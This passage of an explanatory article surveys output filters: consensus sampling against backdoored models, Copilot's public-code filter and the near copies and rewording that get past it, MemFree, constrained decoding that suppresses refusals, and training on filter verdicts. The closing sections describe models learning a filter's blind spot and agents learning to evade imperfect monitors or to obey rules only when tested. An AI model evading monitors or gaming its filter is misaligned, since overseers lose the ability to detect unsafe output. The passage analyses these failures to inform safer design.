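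*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Weaker models outvoting the best one may account for part of that gap. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, which suggests that a panel might do better if a single objection were enough to block a draft. But that rule would also cause more false alarms. If 15 checkers each raise a false alarm on 5% of harmless drafts, independently of one another, only 46% of harmless drafts will pass. That rate would be tolerable for a story generator but not for many other products.

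Choosing the panel for variety helps somewhat. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) selected panels whose members seemed to differ most and compared them with equally capable panels. The varied panels gave fewer wrong majority answers on all ten benchmarks. The largest improvement, 4.3 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions, came on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions. But on that benchmark the varied panels also left 5.5 more questions per 100 unanswered and gave slightly fewer correct answers. Much of the gain came from panels giving no answer because their members disagreed. All of this evidence concerns exam questions and grading, so it is only a rough guide to how safety filters would behave.

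### Redrawing without a filter

A model could hide a credit card number in an ordinary-looking picture, or plant a security hole in a long program, in ways that nobody can reliably detect by inspecting the result. For such cases, Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, propose a method that redraws a limited number of times and then abstains if it has accepted none of the drafts. It judges each draft by how likely several different models would have been to write it, without examining what the draft says.

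The developer supplies a number of models, n, and assumes that at least s of them are safe, without needing to know which. In each round, the system picks one model at random and has it write a draft. It then computes the probability that each of the n models would have produced exactly that draft, and accepts the draft with probability

(average of the s smallest probabilities) / (average of all n probabilities)

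If the system rejects the draft, it starts another round. After R rounds without an acceptance, it abstains.

With three models, two of them safe, the system always accepts a draft that all three were equally likely to write. If one model had a 1 in 1,000 chance of writing the draft and the other two each had a 1 in a billion chance, the system accepts it only about 3 times in a million. A draft containing a hidden message resembles the second case, because only the model that inserted the message was at all likely to write it.

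Kalai and colleagues prove that the chance of an unsafe output is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models. The bound holds for each prompt separately and for any definition of "unsafe", even one nobody has written down. They prove this by noting that, in any one round, the chance that the system outputs a particular text equals the average of the s smallest probabilities the models assign to it. This can't exceed the average over the s safest models, whichever those are. Adding up over all unsafe texts and R rounds gives the bound.

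A system that always abstained would satisfy this guarantee, so the method also needs a limit on abstention. That limit requires the safe models to be in the majority and to overlap, giving substantial probability to the same outputs. The overlap is the sum, over all possible outputs, of the lowest probability that any safe model gives each one. With three models, two of them safe and overlapping by 0.2, the chance of abstaining after R rounds is at most 0.9 to the power R. Getting that below 1% takes 44 rounds, and the output may then be up to 44 times as risky as the safe models. That increase is acceptable if the safe models' risk is one in a billion, but not if it is one in a hundred.

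In a small test, Kalai and colleagues used one image model as all three sources, one of which hid a card number in every picture. Picking a source at random would give an unsafe picture a third of the time. Consensus sampling returned no unsafe pictures in 30 prompts at any setting, and its abstention rate fell from 37% with one round to zero with four. With only 30 prompts, the true unsafe rate could still be as high as 12%. The test was also easy, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. The two safe sources were the same model, so they overlapped completely, and the unsafe source was easy to detect because it assigned its own picture a probability of one.

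The method offers less protection against jailbreaks, because some jailbreaks work on many models at once and can leave too few safe models to rely on. It does better against a backdoor, a hidden trigger planted in one model, because the attacker would have to plant the same trigger in several.

Lack of overlap is a serious obstacle for ordinary chatbots. Two harmless models may phrase the same answer differently, and their overlap can shrink exponentially as the text gets longer. Kalai and colleagues expect the method to work best for short, tightly constrained outputs such as a yes-or-no decision or a chemical formula. Redwood's story generator would be a poor candidate. It could discard half its drafts because a scene can continue in so many harmless ways. That variety also means two safe models would rarely give much probability to the same sentence, so a system using this method would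 nearly always abstain.

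## Copilot's public-code filter and the near copies that pass it

Unlike a story, a familiar piece of code often has one continuation to which a model gives a far higher probability than any other, because the code appeared many times in its training data. For this reason, GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code as a programmer types, sometimes reproduces public code. The programmer may then ship someone else's work without following its licence. In June 2022 GitHub, the code-hosting company that makes Copilot, added an option to block such suggestions. According to GitHub's *Preview* (2022), the filter blocked matches of 150 characters or more, roughly three or four lines, and ignored differences in spacing.

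### What the programmer saw

When the filter blocked a suggestion in the editor, the programmer saw nothing, just as when Copilot had no suggestion. GitHub hadn't published how the filter worked, so outsiders couldn't tell whether Copilot generated another suggestion before showing nothing.

Copilot Chat, which answers questions in a side panel, was more open about blocked responses. It used to show an error message stating that the response had matched public code (Patel, 2024, *Introducing Code Referencing for GitHub Copilot Chat in Visual Studio*). But knowing the reason didn't help much when the request was ordinary. *Response got filtered when tried to change a pom.xml* (showpune, 2024) reports that Copilot Chat wouldn't replace some of the libraries listed in a Java project's configuration file. Such files follow a fixed format, so almost any correct answer looks like thousands of public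 files.

*Overcoming Content Filtering in GitHub Copilot*, a post on GitHub's user forum, advises programmers to reword requests that the filter blocks, which means they do the regenerating themselves. Its author reported blocks in under 1% of their own chat conversations, usually after asking for something generic, such as tests for a whole app. The post suggests making the request specific to the project or asking for less code at a time. A specific request probably produces different code. Asking for less may only keep each piece too short to match, leaving the programmer to assemble the same public code by hand.

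### Rerunning the model, or changing one token

In *Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models*, Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) studied what this kind of filter lets through. They use the term "retroactive censoring" for rerunning a model until a draft passes a check against the training data. This can leave the user with no answer, because a model can assign such a high probability to a memorised passage that it hardly ever generates anything else. A check on the whole draft also misses a passage that starts as a copy and then diverges from the source.

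An alternative called MemFree uses token masking to check the text as the model writes it. If the model's next token and the nine before it would form a 10-token string from the training data, MemFree sets that token's probability to zero and the model picks another. The user sees only the finished text, with no sign that anything changed.

Searching hundreds of gigabytes of training data at every token would be far too slow, so MemFree uses a Bloom filter, a compact record of which strings are in a set. The filter starts as a long row of zeros. To add a string, MemFree runs it through seven hash functions, each of which turns the string into a position in the row, and writes a one at each position. To look up a string, it computes its seven positions the same way. If any of them holds a zero, the string isn't in the set. If all seven hold ones, the string is probably in the set, but other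 strings may have filled those positions.

A Bloom filter never misses a string it holds, but it sometimes reports a match for one it doesn't. MemFree's filter had a false positive rate of about 1%, which requires about 9.6 bits of storage per string. Ippolito and colleagues stored only strings that appeared at least 10 times in the training data, since models mostly memorise repeated text. This cut the filter's size from 40.5 gigabytes to 1.6.

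With an error rate of 1% per string, a 100-token text, which contains 91 overlapping 10-token strings, would have about a 60% chance of at least one false alarm even if all of it were new. Many real matches are harmless too. When Ippolito and colleagues checked a standard set of reference summaries of US bills, 88.6% contained at least one barred string, often part of the name of a law. A system that threw away whole drafts could hardly use a check this strict. MemFree can use it because it replaces one token and continues, but this leaves the rest of a copied passage in place.

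### What MemFree let through

The main experiment used GPT-Neo, the family of models behind Redwood's story generator, in sizes from 125 million to 6 billion parameters. Its training data, an 825-gigabyte collection called the Pile, is public, so the team could check outputs against it. They took passages from the Pile, ranging from rare to heavily repeated, and gave the model the first 50 tokens of each, without trying to trick it. The model then wrote the next 50, always choosing the most probable token that MemFree allowed.

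Ippolito and colleagues compared each output with the real continuation using BLEU, a score from machine translation. BLEU measures how many runs of one to four words two texts share, and ranges from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical texts. They counted anything above 0.75 as a near copy. They chose that threshold by reading examples, and every output they read above it was clearly memorised. One that scored 0.79 reproduced a monologue about nostalgia almost word for word, with "a product" in place of "the product" and "Sweetheart" missing.

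MemFree cut the number of passages that the 6-billion-parameter model reproduced exactly from more than 12,000 to four. Those four appeared fewer than 10 times in the training data, so they weren't in the Bloom filter. Similarity also fell, especially for the most repeated passages, but BLEU scores stayed around 0.6 at every model size.

That is still a lot of overlap, but the rule allows it. In a 50-token continuation of a memorised passage, changing tokens 1, 11, 21, 31 and 41 breaks every 10-token match, even if the other 45 tokens stay the same. If BLEU is computed on tokens, such a text scores about 0.76, just above the near-copy threshold. Most of the outputs that Ippolito and colleagues examined needed fewer than five changes.

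The changes were often trivial. In a passage about condors poisoned by lead ammunition, MemFree blocked the model from writing "Wildlife" in the name of a Californian agency, then blocked "Game", a word from the agency's old name. The model wrote "Wildife" and continued. Elsewhere, the model changed "claim" to "claims" and "Quarter" to "quarter".

Copilot's own filter also let near copies through. Ippolito and colleagues switched on blocking and gave Copilot the openings of some widely copied files, which it sometimes completed with a few small differences. In the standard notice of the GNU General Public License, it dropped the last letter of "redistribute" and capitalized "as" and "or". Copies with changed spacing also got through, although GitHub said the filter ignored spacing. The researchers suspected that the model had replaced tabs with spaces. People could also deliberately get around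 the filter by restyling their prompts.

Some near copies are harmless. Many of those that passed MemFree were lists of numbers, which nobody owns, including one that counted up from 293. The BLEU threshold also misses some copying, since the team saw memorised text in some outputs that scored below it.

### Why the nearest variant comes next

Near copies would pass an exact-match filter even if the filter never changed what the model wrote. Ippolito and colleagues ran the models with no filter and counted near copies as well as exact ones. Measured memorisation rose, and in the worst case it doubled, meaning that half the memorised passages in that case would have passed an exact-match check on the first draft.

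Redrawing after a block lets more near copies through. Suppose a model completes a well-known function with an exact copy 90% of the time, a near copy 8% of the time and new code 2% of the time, and that the filter blocks only exact copies. If the system shows nothing after the first block, 8% of programmers get a near copy. With one retry, 15% do, and with unlimited retries, 80% do. Unlimited retries also raise the share of new code from 2% to 20%, but near copies remain four times as likely.

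MemFree can be more prone to near copies because it works one token at a time. The most probable replacement for a barred token is often a variant of it, such as a plural or a misspelling. The text then still resembles the memorised passage, so the model's next prediction is usually the next memorised word. Ippolito and colleagues describe this as the model "cheating" the filter, but it doesn't require any intent to evade. The filter forbids only exact matches, although the harm comes from substantial copying, and the most likely text that passes is the one closest to the original.

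MemFree raised the BLEU score by more than 0.1 in 0.16% of samples, about 1 in 600. In these samples, the unfiltered model had drifted away from the original, and blocking a token pushed it back. Many of these outputs overlapped heavily with the real continuation. This is too rare to have much effect on the total amount of copying, but it means an exact-match filter can make an individual output closer to the original.

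Ippolito and colleagues advise caution about blocking anything with a high similarity score to stop near copies. Their score is imprecise, so a filter based on it could block a lot of harmless text. The GPT-Neo models they tested are small and old by today's standards. When they repeated the test on Pythia, another model family trained on the Pile, they found more near copying and a slightly weaker effect from MemFree.

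### Rewriting, and copies that share no text

*Certified Mitigation of Worst-Case LLM Copyright Infringement* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) combines regeneration with refusal in a system called BloomScrub. The system looks up every 25-character string of a draft in a Bloom filter of protected text and joins overlapping matches into longer quotes. If any quotes are too long, it points them out to a model, has the model rewrite the draft, and checks again. If a quote is still too long after a set number of rounds, the system can tell the user that it is unable to respond. It can guarantee that no quote above the limit reaches the user only because it can refuse.

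In tests of MemFree and BloomScrub, a model continued news articles. On one set of articles, the longest passage that any output shared with the original was 314 characters without protection, 164 with MemFree and 50 with BloomScrub. The model answered questions about the articles' facts as well with BloomScrub as it did without protection, while its score fell about two points with MemFree.

But BloomScrub still checks only for exact quotes, and total copying fell much less than the length of the longest quote. The most words any output shared with the original in common passages fell from 117 without protection to 88 with MemFree and 84 with BloomScrub. On a second set of articles the drop was larger, from 157 to 91 with MemFree and 63 with BloomScrub. Two texts that report the same facts will inevitably share some wording, so these totals overstate the copying that remains.

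Filtering the training data has a similar problem. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) reports tests of whether a model could still complete memorised sequences after they were removed from the training data. When the filter removed exact 50-token matches, a 1.6-billion-parameter model still completed 40% of the sequences word for word, presumably because near duplicates and fragments remained. Matching on 5-token strings cut this to about 1% but removes far more text. *ParaPO* (2025), which instead trains models to copy less, describes output filtering as a temporary safeguard that does not address the cause.

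Copied code is also hard to detect because two programs can do the same thing without looking alike. In *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026) gave four open models the opening lines of functions from their training data. An AI coding agent then ran each original function and the model's version on about 10 inputs. They counted a function as copied in substance if the two versions agreed on at least 80% of the inputs, their textual similarity was limited (a BLEU score below 0.75), and an earlier version of the model, not yet trained on that data, couldn't do the same.

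Between 0.3% and 3.4% of functions met all three conditions, depending on the model and programming language, while 0.3% to 1.0% were near-verbatim copies that the earlier version hadn't produced. One model reproduced a function's hard-coded values for particular cities in completely restructured code. The later models had also trained on other code, so some of these matches may come from better programming skills rather than memory.

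Meeus and colleagues didn't filter the models' output. If a developer added a filter and the system generated a new version whenever the text was too similar, some of the versions that passed would be restructured copies. How much this matters depends on the code. Copyright generally protects how a program is written more than what it does, so the greater worry may be trade secrets, such as a company's trading rules.

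A filter that caught such copies would also be slow. The agent took between two and five minutes per function, while GitHub (2023) gives its public-code check 10 to 20 milliseconds. Having a language model compare the two programs is quicker than running them. At a false alarm rate of 1%, the best such judge caught 68% of the functions that behaved the same, while text comparison caught at most 29%.

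### Showing the match

GitHub decided fairly early that blocking matches wasn't enough. It gave the example of a line that starts apps built with React, a popular web toolkit. The line appears in thousands of files because it is the conventional way to start such an app, and programmers gain nothing if Copilot hides it. GitHub promised a feature that would show the source of a match instead. This feature, code referencing, entered private beta in August 2023. It became generally available in September 2024, going by the date of Microsoft (2024), which announced a version for its Azure cloud.

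Programmers can now choose between "Block" and "Allow". In most Copilot products, Block still hides any suggestion that matches public code over about 150 characters. GitHub says this includes near matches but doesn't define them. Allow shows the suggestion with links to the public files containing the matching code and the name of any licence GitHub found.

GitHub says that under 1% of Copilot's suggestions match public code. It reported almost no matches in existing applications, where Copilot has plenty of surrounding code to adapt to, and far more in empty or nearly empty files. By contrast, *On the Possibility of Breaking Copyleft Licenses When Reusing Code* (2025) found that giving ChatGPT more context made its code more likely to closely match existing code under copyleft licences, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to share it on the same terms. Most of ChatGPT's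 code was still quite different. Context probably makes a match less likely when it comes from the programmer's own project, and more likely when it resembles the project the public code came from.

Code referencing may leave the programmer to work out whom to credit and which terms apply, because a match often appears in dozens or hundreds of repositories, sometimes with conflicting licences. GitHub had already promised to cover business customers against copyright claims if they used Block. It extended the promise to those who use code referencing, but only if they comply with the licences the feature cites.

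The notices also miss some copies. In the editor, Copilot checks only suggestions that the programmer accepts without changes. The search index covers only public GitHub repositories, and GitHub updates it only every few months. Because the comparison still relies on matching text, a copy with enough small changes will get no notice.

Even so, disclosure avoids the selection problem. In the well-known function example, 90% of programmers would get the exact copy with its source attached, and 8% would get a near copy without a source. With unlimited silent redrawing, 80% would get an unsourced near copy. A developer who cares about giving credit should prefer the labelled exact copy. A developer who can't use the code under any licence would still need a block, preferably one the programmer can see.

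Other tools can look for sources outside GitHub's index. *CodeGenLink* (2025) describes one that has a language model search the web for pages related to the generated code, then compares the code with what it finds and shows the likely origin and licence. The tool can use methods designed to detect reworked copies as well as plain text comparison, so it may catch some near copies that a stricter text match would miss.

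GitHub has since moved further towards disclosure for its coding agent, which works through whole tasks in the background. *Demystifying GitHub Copilot Security Controls* (jorgebalderas, November 2025) noted that the filter for public code didn't apply to the agent. *Copilot coding agent supports code referencing* (GitHub, February 2026) announced that the agent would highlight matches in its session logs, with links to the original code, even when the setting is Block. A company that has chosen to block public code can therefore still get it from the agent, and will find out only if someone reads the log.

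## Forcing output to fit a rule as it is written

MemFree blocks individual tokens to stop a model from copying. Developers use the same technique, token masking, far more often to make output fit a format that other software can read. The usual format is JSON, which stores data in named fields. A schema lists those fields and the values each may take. For example, a hotel's booking app might require a date, a number of guests and one of three room types. A missing bracket can crash the program that reads the output.

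Rejection sampling would eventually produce valid JSON, but Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding* that it becomes impractically slow when the rule is strict and the text is long, because nearly every draft fails. Constrained decoding instead applies the rule as the model writes. The developer supplies a grammar, a set of rules for building valid text. Before each token, a parser works out which tokens could still lead to valid text. The software blocks all other tokens and scales up the probabilities of the allowed ones so that they add up to one. The first finished draft then obeys the rule, but it may be a text the model would hardly ever have written without the constraint.

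### How masking changes the answer

A hypothetical model opens its answer with A 90% of the time and with B 10% of the time, under a rule that permits both. It writes a valid ending 1% of the time after A and 90% of the time after B.

With rejection sampling, 900 of every 1,000 drafts open with A, and 9 of those are valid. The other 100 open with B, and 90 of those are valid. So 99 drafts pass, and about 9% of them open with A. The system needs about ten drafts to get one that passes.

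Token masking needs only one draft. Both openings are legal, so the model still picks A 90% of the time. The software then blocks every ending except the valid one, which the model would have chosen 1 time in 100, so 90% of users get the A text.

Masking multiplies the probability of A's valid text by 100 and of B's by only 1.1, while rejection sampling multiplies both by about 10. Masking also moves the output further from the model's original behaviour, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 4.2 compared with 2.3 for rejection sampling. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) shows that this distortion adds up over the steps and can become large when a format repeatedly bars the tokens the model favours. In its example, a model that would have written "The answer is 14." has to start with a curly bracket, and gives 27 in valid JSON.

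Park and colleagues demonstrated the effect with Mixtral, an open model. When they prompted it for a string of zeros and ones ending in 1, about 90% of its answers did. They then used masking to impose a grammar that allowed only 00000 and five-digit strings starting with 1, and just 30% of the strings ended in 1. The model was about equally likely to start with either digit, and after a 0, the only string allowed was 00000. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) works out the same case for a model that gives every string the same probability. The grammar allows 17 strings, so 00000 should appear 1 time in 17, but with masking it appears half the time.

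### Correcting the distortion

To remove the distortion, the software would have to multiply each token's probability by the chance that the model, left alone, would then finish a valid text. In the A and B example, A gets a weight of 0.9 × 0.01 and B gets 0.1 × 0.9, which restores A's 9% share. Computing these chances exactly would require following every possible continuation, so Park and colleagues estimate them from earlier drafts.

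The ASAp method starts with ordinary masking and records how much probability the barred tokens held. If the first draft opens with A, this record shows that only 1% of what follows A is valid, and the chance of A on the second draft falls from 90% to 8%. Once a draft has also opened with B, the chance of A settles at the correct 9%.

Real tasks have far more branches. Park and colleagues drew 2,000 samples from Mistral-7B, a small model, for each of 36 problems. On one string-processing problem, ASAp produced 1,588 correct programs and masking produced 12. On another, ASAp produced 69 and masking produced 363. Across the string problems that both methods could solve, ASAp was correct 73% less often on average. It often converged slowly, and masking sometimes favoured the most likely program by chance. Even perfect correction only restores the model's original relative probabilities, which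 helps if the model gives correct programs high probability.

Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues address both speed and distortion in *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling*. Checking every token in a vocabulary of more than 100,000 is slow unless the rule is simple enough to prepare in advance. Their method draws one token and checks only that one. If the rule bars the token, the method removes it and draws again. This gives the same output probabilities as masking but usually takes only two or three checks per step. On a pattern-matching task, it took 0.13 seconds per example, compared with 6.9 seconds for full masking, with no loss of accuracy.

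To correct the distortion as well, the method keeps drawing after the first legal token until it finds another. It then estimates the share of probability that the rule leaves open at that step as

Z = (1 − ψ) / (n + 1)

where ψ is the combined probability of the tokens it rejected before the first success, and n is the number it rejected in total. Single estimates can be far off, but they average out to the true share. The system writes several drafts side by side, weights each by its estimates, and periodically drops drafts with low weights and copies those with high ones. In the A and B example, 100 drafts would include about 90 that open with A, each with a weight near 0.01, and 10 that open with B, each with a weight near 0.9. The A drafts then carry 9% of the total weight, as they should.

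The table gives the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B models on three of the tasks. For JSON, accuracy means matching the schema. The uncorrected method scores below 100% because the checker can't detect every violation before the document is complete.

| Task | No rule | Rule on each token, uncorrected | Ten whole drafts, invalid ones discarded | Five drafts, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSON documents | 68.3% | 78.1% | 84.5% | 90.3% |
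| Database queries | 53.0% | 56.9% | 60.0% | 60.8% |
| Planning goals | 3.2% | 18.0% | 20.5% | 52.8% |

Drawing whole drafts beat the uncorrected token-by-token method on all three tasks, though it took longer. The corrected method took 10.5 seconds per example on JSON, compared with 6.2 for whole drafts, but it was faster than whole drafts on the planning task. On two other tasks, where the checker could always tell whether a partial text could still be completed validly, correction made almost no difference to accuracy.

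### Asking for a format costs more than enforcing it

Distortion explains only a small part of the accuracy that models lose when they have to write in a fixed format. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, tested six open models on mathematics, science and logic problems. Asking for a format such as JSON lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average, and enforcing it by masking lowered accuracy by another 1.6. Masking raised the share of valid outputs from 56% to 92%, but the extra valid outputs did not raise accuracy. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) describes the danger for small models as "wrong answer, valid schema".

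Three of the four commercial models that Lee and colleagues tested lost little or no accuracy when asked to use a particular format. But when masking forced one of these three, GPT-5.4-nano, to write XML, its accuracy in mathematics fell by 59 points, and it filled the answer field with phrases such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." The older GPT-5-nano didn't have this problem, so a developer can't assume that a newer model will handle a given format better.

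For the open models, the best remedy was to let the model answer freely and then convert the answer to the required format. This improved accuracy significantly in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened it in two, but used roughly twice as many tokens. Developers can also train a model to suit the grammar. *GrammarRL* (2026) reports that this training produces an average gain of 9.8 points and adds no overhead when the model is in use.

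### From grammars to safety filters

A JSON document is either valid or invalid, and if the developer only needs a valid one, any text that passes the check will do. A safety filter, by contrast, only estimates harm, and its estimates are less reliable on unfinished answers.

In the A and B example, suppose A opens a set of overdose instructions and B opens advice to call for help. The filter recognises the instructions only once the amounts appear, and it misses the 1% of drafts that give the amounts in teaspoons. If the system refuses at the first block, 0.9% of requests produce the instructions. If it redraws until a draft passes, 9% do. If it instead applies the filter to each token and bars every continuation the filter would recognise, 90% do, because most answers have already opened with A and can then finish only with the teaspoon version.

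Correcting the distortion would reduce this to 9%, the same as unlimited redrawing, because both methods are designed to produce the same mix of outputs. That is still higher than the 0.9% that refusal achieves. If the filter recognised A as dangerous from its first words, however, it would bar A immediately and every user would get the advice. Token-by-token filtering can therefore work very well if the filter detects the harm where the harmful and harmless answers diverge, but very badly if it detects the harm later.

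The share of probability the rule leaves open could also serve as a warning. In the example it drops to 1% after A, which shows the system is forcing the model into something it would almost never write. A developer could have the system refuse at that point.

Without such a measure, masking leaves little to audit because there is no rejected draft to store. *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes a JSON schema that barred the token that begins a tool call (a request to run another program, such as a search). The models produced valid JSON with no sign that masking had blocked the call, and developers had to trace the source code to find out why the tool calls were missing.

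### Formats with no room to refuse

Masking can prevent a refusal in the same way. Suppose the parent with the paracetamol question uses an app whose schema requires a dose in milligrams and a risk level of "low", "medium" or "high". If the model's best response is to tell the parent to ring a poison line, the schema has no field for that, and under strict masking the model has to supply a number instead.

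In *PhantomFill*, Usman (2026) tested a related problem, in which the honest answer is that there is no evidence. He showed 13 models a social media post with thousands of likes but no visible replies, and asked how people had reacted. When answering in prose, GPT-5.5 invented a reaction in one of 40 trials. When the prompt asked for JSON with required fields and no way to decline, it invented one in all 40. When every field also allowed an answer such as "insufficient evidence", it never did.

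By contrast, Claude Haiku 4.5 broke the required format in all 40 trials to explain that it couldn't fill in the fields, and Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 39 of 53. These explanations were honest, but a program expecting JSON would have treated them as a crash. The nine open models mostly ignored the option to decline and invented a reaction in 60% to 100% of trials.

Usman only asked these models to follow the format, so they could break it. He also enforced it by masking on five open models, which then invented a reaction in 98% to 100% of trials. This is weak evidence of how masking affects a model that would otherwise decline, because the same five had already invented reactions in at least 82% of trials when answering in prose. Testing Haiku or Opus under masking would be more informative.

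The type of field mattered too. Usman gave support tickets to GPT-5.5 for phone calls that nobody had transcribed. The model invented the customer's mood in all 20 trials because it had to pick from a fixed list. It never invented a quotation, because that field accepted any text and the model could write "no quote available". A developer can therefore let the model answer honestly by adding a free-text field or by adding an option such as "unknown" to each list.

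Adding a "None" option may not be enough for small models. Lee (2026), in *Repair, Not Improvement*, gave three models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters a request and a list of ten tools. Each model had to choose a suitable tool or answer "None". In English, the smallest model correctly declined 65% of the time when it could write freely, but only 35.5% of the time when masking restricted it to the ten names and "None". Across the six combinations of model and language, the restricted format significantly reduced correct refusals in four and significantly increased them in none. It also improved the choice of tool in all six, so a developer who measured only tool choice would think the change had worked.

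Some of the loss came from cutting the answer off after one line, which a strict format also does. For the smallest model in Korean, the cut-off alone lowered correct refusals by 20 points, and masking then restored 19.5 points. Most of the refusals that masking recovered had previously been unreadable output. In an exploratory analysis, Lee found that the probability removed by masking barely predicted lost refusals below about 48%, but strongly predicted them above that. This gives some support for using the open share as a warning, though only for small models on one kind of task.

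### A separate place for the refusal

OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* states that a model can still refuse an unsafe request when a developer has set a schema, and that the refusal then appears in a separate field outside the schema. The current guide, *Structured Outputs*, explains that a refusal won't necessarily fit the schema. The developer's program has to check for this field and decide what to show. If it reads only the form, the parent may get an error message or a blank screen.

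The refusal field is for unsafe requests, so it doesn't solve the problem that Usman studied, which was questions without evidence. OpenAI warns in its guide that the model always tries to follow the schema and may make things up if the input has nothing to do with it. Developers must mark every field as required, though they can allow a field to hold "null", meaning no value. OpenAI suggests telling the model in the prompt to return empty values or a set sentence when the input doesn't fit. Developers therefore have to set up "I don't know" responses themselves, although the field for safety refusals is provided automatically.

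A strict format that includes a refusal signal can make refusals easier for software to detect than they are in prose. *Model w/ Guardrails Disabled Still Frequently Refuses to Summarize Text*, a thread on Apple's developer forum from the iOS 26 test period, describes an app that summarises news with Apple's on-device model. The developer had switched to a more permissive mode, which stopped the error messages from Apple's safety checks. But the model still refused to summarise many articles, with sentences such as "the article contains unsafe content", and the app had to determine from the text whether it had received a summary.

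An Apple engineer replied that an app can catch refusals only with guided generation, in which the output has to fit a structure the developer defines. In plain text, software can't always distinguish a refusal from an answer. The engineer also warned against relying on the model's stated reason for refusing. The model had summarized some of the refused articles with guided generation and the normal safety checks on, so the developer was running much of the news through the model twice, without knowing in advance which mode would produce a summary.

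## Training a model on its filter's verdicts

Redrawing changes which drafts reach the user but leaves the model unchanged. A developer can make the selection lasting by training the model on the filter's verdicts. One way is to save the drafts that passed and train the next version on them. Another is reinforcement learning, in which software scores the model's outputs, giving blocked drafts a lower score, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. *Don't Walk the Line* (Ball and Haupt, 2026) describes training a model to avoid its filter as a standard approach.

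### How training can raise the miss rate

For the dangerous prompt in the earlier calculation, 900 of every 1,000 drafts are harmful and the filter misses 5% of those. Redrawing doesn't change the miss rate, because each new draft comes from the same model. The filter passes 45 harmful drafts and 98 harmless ones. Suppose the developer trains the next model on these 143 drafts, and it learns to write harmful and harmless answers in the same proportions. Then 31.5% of its drafts are harmful, down from 90%.

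The new miss rate depends on why the 45 harmful drafts got through. If the filter missed them by chance, they have nothing in common for the model to learn, and the filter will miss 5% of the new harmful drafts too. But if all 45 stated the overdose in teaspoons, which this filter never recognises, the new model will state every overdose in teaspoons and the filter will miss all of them.

| Dangerous prompt, all misses from one blind spot | Before training | After training on passed drafts |
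|---|---|---|
| Drafts that are harmful | 90% | 31.5% |
| Miss rate | 5% | 100% |
| Harm delivered, refusing at the first block | 4.5% | 31.5% |
| Harm delivered, unlimited redrawing | 31.5% | About 32% |

With unlimited redrawing, this much harm already got through before the training. After the training, refusing no longer helps, because the filter blocks hardly anything. A developer who watches only the block rate would see it fall from 86% to about 1% and might conclude that the model had become safe.

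A partial blind spot produces the same result more slowly. If teaspoons account for half of the 45 misses and chance for the rest, the miss rate rises to 51% after one round of training and 98% after two. Real training won't match these proportions exactly, and a model may also extend the habit to prompts that weren't in the data.

What the system does after a block also affects the training data. Suppose it refuses at the first block, and the developer trains on the conversations as users saw them. The same 1,000 requests now yield 857 refusals and the 45 harmful answers, so the next model writes a harmful answer only 4.5% of the time. But the next model is worse for people like the parent asking about paracetamol. If the filter blocks 90% of the drafts for that question, the next model learns to refuse it about 90% of the time, and will keep doing so even if the developer later fixes the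 filter.

### What a reward adds

Training on passed drafts keeps the harmful and harmless ones in the proportions the filter left. Reinforcement learning may increase the harmful share, because it usually also rewards helpfulness, and a helpfulness scorer may rate overdose instructions above a polite refusal.

Developers commonly limit how far this training can go by penalising the model for moving away from its original behaviour, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. The best-scoring model then multiplies each output's original probability by e^(r/β), where r is the reward and β is the weight of the penalty, and rescales the results to add up to one. If the teaspoon instructions earn one point more than the harmless answers and β is 0.5, the ratio of instructions to harmless answers grows by a factor of e², or about 7.4. That ratio started at 45 to 98, so the instructions end up as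 77% of the drafts that pass.

*Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) analyses the same incentive in AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer. An agent earns a reward for completing its task and a penalty if an imperfect monitor detects that it broke a safety rule. If breaking the rule adds 1 point to the reward and detection subtracts 10, breaking it raises the expected reward whenever the chance of detection is below 10%. More training can make the agent less safe by making it better at evading the monitor. A better monitor helps, but the agent can learn to evade that one too.

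Baum also doubts that separate safety training would solve the problem, because an agent that can distinguish safety exercises from real tasks may learn to follow the rules only in the exercises. These arguments are about incentives, but a model can only learn a rewarded violation if it happens to try one during training, and experiments are needed to show how often that happens. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common, so data may soon replace some of these arguments.

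### Rewarding distance from the threshold

The filter in Ball and Haupt's main experiments scores each draft from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be unsafe, and blocks anything that scores 0.5 or more. A reward for avoiding blocks is the same for a score of 0.45 as for 0.02, so the model gains nothing by making a draft safer once it is under the threshold. Ball and Haupt argue that drafts will gather near the threshold, where a small error can let a harmful answer through or block a harmless one. This is plausible, but they didn't train a model on such a reward, so their experiments don't test whether it happens.

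They propose a different reward, which they call boundary guidance:

R = u + |t − 0.5|

Here t is the filter's score and u is a second model's rating of the answer's quality. A draft that scores 0.45 earns 0.05 from the last term, and one that scores 0.02 earns 0.48. A clearly unsafe draft that scores 0.98 also earns 0.48, since the filter will block it. The reasoning is that showing a draft and blocking it are equally good at a well-chosen threshold, and one is better than the other further away, so the system as a whole does worst with drafts at the threshold.

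Ball and Haupt trained four open models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on 7,880 prompts. About half were jailbreaks, and most of the rest were ordinary instructions. Llama Guard 2, an open safety classifier from Meta, was the filter in both training and testing. GPT-4.1 then rated what the user would see, from 0 to 3 for harm and from 1 to 4 for helpfulness. A blocked answer got the lowest score on both scales. For comparison, Ball and Haupt also trained each model on u alone.

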